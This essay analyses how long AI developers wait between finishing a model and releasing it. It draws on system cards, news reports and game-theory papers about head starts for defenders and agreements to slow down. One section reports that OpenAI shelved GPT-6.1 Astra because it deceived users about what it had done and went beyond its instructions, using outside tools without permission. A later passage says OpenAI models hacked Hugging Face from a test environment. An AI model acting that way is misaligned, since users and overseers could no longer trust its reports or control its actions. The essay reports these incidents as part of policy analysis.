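According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the model finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release on March 14, 2023. In those months, more than 50 outside experts probed the model for dangerous behavior, and OpenAI retrained it to refuse harmful requests and added monitoring. By OpenAI's measurements, the released version answered requests for forbidden content 82% less often than GPT-3.5 did.

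Only the first stage of GPT-4's training ended in August. OpenAI kept changing the model all winter, and ran its own adversarial tests of the launch version on March 10, four days before the release. If a model is ready only when its developer has tested the version that customers will get, OpenAI held GPT-4 for four days at most and spent the other seven months working on it.

OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would set off a race in which firms lowered their safety standards, and it gave this as one reason for spending six months on safety before the launch. It also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how changes to the launch would affect the danger of a race. They expected that either waiting another six months or publicizing the launch more quietly would reduce the danger. OpenAI wrote that quiet publicity had done little in recent launches when people could easily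 try something new themselves. It didn't explain why it decided against the longer delay.

Anthropic introduced Claude on the same day, after an even longer wait of between nine months and a year. Six days earlier, the company had written in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It said it had since begun to release Claude because publicly available models were no longer so far behind.

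If Anthropic described its motives accurately, it waited for rivals to nearly catch up so that its own release would not push the public frontier forward, which is the opposite of counter-programming. Even so, OpenAI reportedly rushed out ChatGPT in late 2022 because it had heard that Anthropic was working on a chatbot. Anthropic may also have had practical reasons to wait, since a company barely a year old would have struggled to find the chips and staff to serve the public.

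Three years later, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview for a different reason. The model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers on its own, so Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners, for defending computer systems. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it let staff use an early version from February 24, 2026, after spending 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage the company's own systems. It had never done this check for an earlier model. The card is dated April 7, 42 days after staff got the model. Anthropic noted that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to restrict the release.

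Anthropic never released Mythos Preview to the public. In June, it released a newer model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for trusted partners (Anthropic, 2026). Fable 5 came out on June 9, which was 105 days after Anthropic's staff started using Mythos Preview.

| Model | Start of the interval | Release | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Claude | First version trained, spring 2022 | Mar. 14, 2023, on request | 9 to 12 months |
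| GPT-4 | First stage of training finished, August 2022 | Mar. 14, 2023 | About 7 months |
| o3-mini | Altman called it finished, Jan. 17, 2025 | Jan. 31, 2025 | 14 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff got an early version, Feb. 24, 2026 | Apr. 7, 2026, partners only | 42 days |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Training data ends, June 2026 | Sept. 1, 2026 | 3 months at most |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI judged it possibly Critical for cyberattacks, Aug. 7, 2026 | Sept. 3, 2026 | 27 days |

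The interval has probably shortened from many months to weeks, but the starting points in the table vary too widely to tell by how much. OpenAI must have had a working version of Astra before August 7, so 27 days is a minimum. Fable 5.1 was an update to a model that Anthropic already sold, whereas GPT-4 was a new generation. The time given to early users also suggests that the interval has shortened. GPT-4's outside testers had six months, some of o3's had less than a week, and the customers who tried GPT-5.2 early had it for several weeks.

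A seven-month wait like GPT-4's would be hard to justify commercially now. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, Fable 5.1 on September 1, and Fable 5.2 by November 10. If it had held Fable 5 for another seven months, the model would have come out after both of its successors.

Few of these waits look like attempts to time a release for publicity. The six-week wait with Mythos Preview ended in a release to a few partners, which is a poor way to draw attention away from a rival. OpenAI's two-week wait with o3-mini was short enough that it could have been timed for publicity, but Altman had announced the approximate date before DeepSeek released R1.

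### How long a head start should last

Anthropic's partners had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) studies whether such a head start helps, using a game between an AI lab, a defender who fixes software flaws, and an attacker who exploits them.

The lab moves first by committing to a number of weeks, *W*, during which the defender has the new model and the attacker has only the previous one. If *W* is zero, both get the new model at once. The lab can also withhold it from both.

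The defender and the attacker then each take one step a week. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or can work backward from the patch once the defender has shipped it. Each step may fail, and a better model makes success more likely. The lab chooses *W* to maximize

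*U*(*W*) = *u*(*W*) − *cW*,

where *u* is the defender's welfare, which falls with the damage that attacks do, and *c* is what each week of delay costs the lab.

Landolt and colleagues found that giving both attacker and defender a better model doesn't help the defender much. When both moved from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, attacks became about a quarter more frequent and the defender's losses barely changed. Both sides worked faster, but the attacker had fewer steps to finish and did its damage earlier, while users installed patches no faster than before. Giving the defender a head start did help. For the step from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the lab's best choice was a 24-week head start, which made attacks about a fifth less frequent than they would be with an immediate public release.

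The case for some head start is stronger than the case for 168 days. Nobody has measured how likely each step is to succeed with a given model, so Landolt and colleagues had GPT-5.1 play five security experts and estimate the chances from benchmark results. When they varied these estimates at random, a head start remained the best policy in 80% to 95% of cases, depending on the pair of models. The best length was less stable, at 24 weeks (168 days) with two flaws to compete over and 12 weeks with one. It also depends on the weekly cost of delay, which they had to assume.

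The game has only one lab, and this matters most for launch timing. If a rival released an equally capable model to everyone in week 10, the attacker would use that one, and the first lab would be holding its model back without protecting anybody. In Zhang and colleagues' data on the OpenRouter marketplace, Anthropic's competitors released a frontier model about every five weeks, so four or five would arrive during a 24-week head start. Not all of them would be as good at hacking, but a lab that expected even one that was would have reason to choose a shorter head start. Fear of losing customers would be another reason.

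Anthropic's nine-week head start was shorter than either estimate, but attackers didn't get unrestricted access when it ended, because Fable 5 had classifiers to block dangerous requests and only trusted partners got Mythos 5. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used early access to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities, roughly ten times as many as with Opus 4.6.

### When the government decides

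On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It used export controls, the rules on sending sensitive technology abroad. Fable 5 had been out for three days. Anthropic restored both models on July 1, 19 days after the order.

An executive order that same month had called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but Lawfare, a website about law and national security, argued in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that the result was a licensing system in practice. It cited Anthropic's withdrawal and GPT-5.6, which OpenAI at first released only narrowly at the government's request.

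A thirty-day review is long compared with recent holding times. If officials started only after a firm had finished its own tests, they could double the wait for a model like Astra. If they instead tested a late snapshot of the model while the firm ran its own tests, the review might not add to the wait. A review of the same length for every firm would delay all of them without changing who launched first.

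Anthropic's withdrawal might have shown how a firm behaves when a rival leaves the market. OpenAI should have slowed down a little if it was timing its launches against rivals, since it had less to fear, but might have hurried to fill the gap if it was mainly interested in customers. It opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, two weeks into Anthropic's absence, and released the model generally on July 9, eight days after Anthropic's models had returned. The wait for a general release wasn't entirely OpenAI's choice, because the government was holding it back too.

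The dates do show that officials can keep a finished model off the market even when competition favors releasing it. Anthropic had finished, tested and launched its models before it had to withdraw them. OpenAI had a model good enough to preview while its closest competitor's best products were unavailable. Despite this excellent commercial opportunity, it waited 13 days to release the model to everyone.

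### The model OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI called off a launch because of its own test results. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported in The Wall Street Journal on September 28 that the company had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within days or weeks. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report, also described plans for an October debut in ChatGPT and Codex.

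Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to go beyond its instructions, continuing without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision the same day and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

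This is the clearest case in which a model's readiness decided its launch date. The launch was close, and the model was more capable than anything OpenAI was selling. The company stood to gain from looking careful after a summer in which its agents had repeatedly misbehaved. It also had a business reason, since customers won't trust an agent that lies about its work and uses their accounts without permission. But these were reasons to take the test results seriously, and the results still decided whether the model was released.

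The decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra contrasts with the launch of GPT-4o in May 2024, when OpenAI's leaders agreed to substitute an earlier version if the tests found anything alarming, so that the launch could go ahead on the chosen day. In 2026 OpenAI had less need to launch on a particular day. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, described the company as releasing models "at breakneck speed". GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and Sol and Luna had followed it the week before the news. The day after the news, OpenAI launched another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, at its developer conference. A firm that releases something every few weeks can drop one model and still have something new for its customers and the press. Frequent releases may leave less time for testing, but they also make it easier to cancel a model that tests badly.

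Anthropic didn't visibly change its plans. It had said on September 22 that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 would arrive over the coming weeks, and they came out on September 28 and October 7. Fable 5.2 followed Fable 5.1 by ten weeks at most, compared with twelve weeks between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. If Anthropic released quickly only because OpenAI did, the later gap should have been longer, since OpenAI had shelved its next flagship. This is only weak evidence that Anthropic had other reasons, because GPT-6 Astra was still on sale and Anthropic would have expected a replacement soon. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the shelving set OpenAI back by perhaps a month.

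### Calls to slow down and the launches of September 22

Dario Amodei published a post titled "We must pace the frontier" ten days before Anthropic and OpenAI released models within hours of each other on September 22. He proposed slowing the development of the most advanced AI so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Altman supported the proposal on X, which Nolan called "a rare moment of solidarity" between the two men.

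The idea had wide support in the industry. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) noted that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk also backed it. The paper cited a July statement, signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, that urged the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

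Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, about an hour before OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Both firms cut prices. Anthropic promised to pass on the savings from a more efficient model and raised its customers' usage limits. OpenAI priced its models for developers 50% below a promotion it was already running on GPT-5.6, and below Anthropic's prices. Ara Kharazian, the economist at Ramp, described a price war in which the firms were bringing out cheaper models and also charging less for their most expensive ones.

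These were the first models either firm had released since the calls for a slowdown. Nolan pointed out in *Fortune* that none of them was a major step up in capability, and so did not count them as frontier models. His standard fairly describes what Amodei wanted to slow, but his conclusion fits Sol and Luna better than Opus 5.5. Anthropic said Opus 5.5 performed at the level of its flagship, Fable 5.1, and it beat Fable 5.1 on some tests of agentic work. Anthropic also gave it the tier of safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity, biology and AI development that it had previously reserved for Fable 5.1. Opus 5.5 is a frontier model because it needs its developer's strongest safeguards, even if it advances the frontier very little.

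Firms that slowed frontier work could still compete by making existing capabilities cheaper, faster and more reliable. Nolan suggested that the fight for everyday business customers could matter more to their future than having the most powerful model. A leading developer that stopped releasing models altogether would soon lose most of its customers, but one that held back only its frontier models would keep many customers who care mainly about price, though nobody has estimated how many.

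Slowing progress at the frontier would achieve less if near-frontier capability kept getting cheaper. When its price halves, many more people can use it, including people with bad intentions, and AI firms can run more copies of such models in their own research. The most capable model could get no better for a year while the total work AI did, good and bad, grew several times over.

It also means that launch dates are a poor way to check whether firms are keeping their commitments. The number of releases in a month might not reflect how much frontier progress firms made in that month.

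### Research behind closed doors

OpenAI's actions in 2026 show how much the pace of releases can differ from the pace of research. That summer, the company paused training for two weeks but kept working on products for customers. In September, it shelved a product but kept developing future models, which Zeff reported it expected to be even more capable. Customers would have noticed only the shelved product, although the training pause did more to slow research.

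An unreleased model can also help its developer build the next one. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before anyone outside had regular access. Anthropic concluded that the model fell short of its policy's threshold, which is the ability to compress two years of AI progress into one, but held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". If internal models become that useful, delaying their release might speed up research, because the chips that would have served customers could run experiments instead.

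Rivals that have agreed to slow down can see each other's launches but not each other's research. Fudenberg and Koh modeled the problem this creates for such an agreement. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to improve their technology, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and institutions, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment when either firm's capability is above the threshold, but only then, and it would end both firms' profits forever.

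Until then, a firm with capability *A*<sub>1</sub> and a rival with capability *A*<sub>2</sub> earns profits at the rate

exp(*αA*<sub>1</sub> − *βA*<sub>2</sub>),

where *α* is larger than *β* and both are positive. Each firm gains from its own progress and loses from its rival's, but both gain if they advance together.

Racing at full speed instead of keeping to the threshold raises the growth rate of both firms' profits by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). If the risk of disaster from racing, expressed as a constant rate, is lower than this, the firms will not pace themselves forever. If it is higher than (1 − *g*)*α*, racing by both is no longer stable, because a firm that is ahead does better to slow down for a while even if its rival doesn't. Between the two values, racing by both firms and pacing by both are each an equilibrium, so what each firm does depends on what it expects of the other.

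In one of the paper's examples, *α* is 2, *β* is 1, *g* is one half and the firms discount future profits at a rate of 3. The two limits are then 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. Two equal firms that pace themselves forever each get a value of 0.400 per unit of current profit, 16% more than the 0.345 they get if both race. But a firm slightly ahead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets 0.340, which is 1.5% less than if it had raced too. Amodei and other executives describe much the same problem when they say no company can slow down alone.

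### Secrecy and agreements to slow down

Fudenberg and Koh then added a lag, *L*, between when a firm improves its internal model and when it deploys the improvement. The rival sees the improvement only when the firm deploys it. Each firm keeps to the agreed pace as long as its rival's deployed models are consistent with that pace, and races forever once they aren't. A firm that cheats can therefore race unseen for a time *L* and build a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival responds.

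How much secrecy an agreement can survive depends on the risk. Suppose that the danger above the threshold is a constant 0.9 and everything else is as in the example. A firm that cheats then gets

*B*(*L*) = 1/2.4 − (1/2.4 − 1/2.9) e<sup>−2.4*L*</sup>.

With no lag this is 0.345, the same as racing openly, so cheating gains nothing over the 0.400 from pacing. It reaches 0.400 when *L* is about 0.61, and with any longer lag cheating pays and the agreement fails. If the risk is only 0.6, the longest lag that an agreement can survive is about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long. At a risk of 1 or more, pacing can last with any lag. (The units of time are arbitrary, so only the comparison between these figures means anything.)

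A firm that tests a model for seven months before releasing it looks more careful than one that takes three weeks, but its rivals also know less about what it has. If they suspect it is using the time to get ahead, they have a reason to hurry. The first Claude is a mild example, since OpenAI reportedly responded to a rumor about a product Anthropic was holding back.

Firms can shorten the lag without testing less by letting outsiders see their internal models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an evaluator in the company, such as METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do. Rivals would then learn about a jump in capability when it happened instead of months later, at launch. Firms might resist because this information would help rivals plan their own launches, but an evaluator could report how capable a model was without revealing how the firm built it or when it would be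 released.

Several of the model's assumptions make agreement look easier than it probably is. The model has only two firms, and no third developer can take their customers while they wait. Its safety threshold rises by itself, but in practice much safety research needs access to advanced models, which was one of Anthropic's reasons for building them. The model also assumes that both firms know how great the danger is.

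OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face from a test environment, but the version with a lag assumes that internal models are harmless until the firm deploys them. If hidden progress is dangerous as soon as it happens, cheating is less attractive than that version implies, because the firm takes on the risk at once but has to wait for the profit. Its rival, though, would be exposed to a danger it couldn't see.

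The hardest assumption to accept is that the firms share knowledge of the danger. Amodei and Altman have both called for pacing, but they may not agree on how likely a disaster is, and the firms' choices in the game depend on the risk they believe in. If one company's leaders privately put the risk below the lower limit, they will want to race however quickly they can detect cheating by others. An evaluator who could show both firms the same evidence of danger might therefore do more for an agreement than one who only reported each firm's progress.
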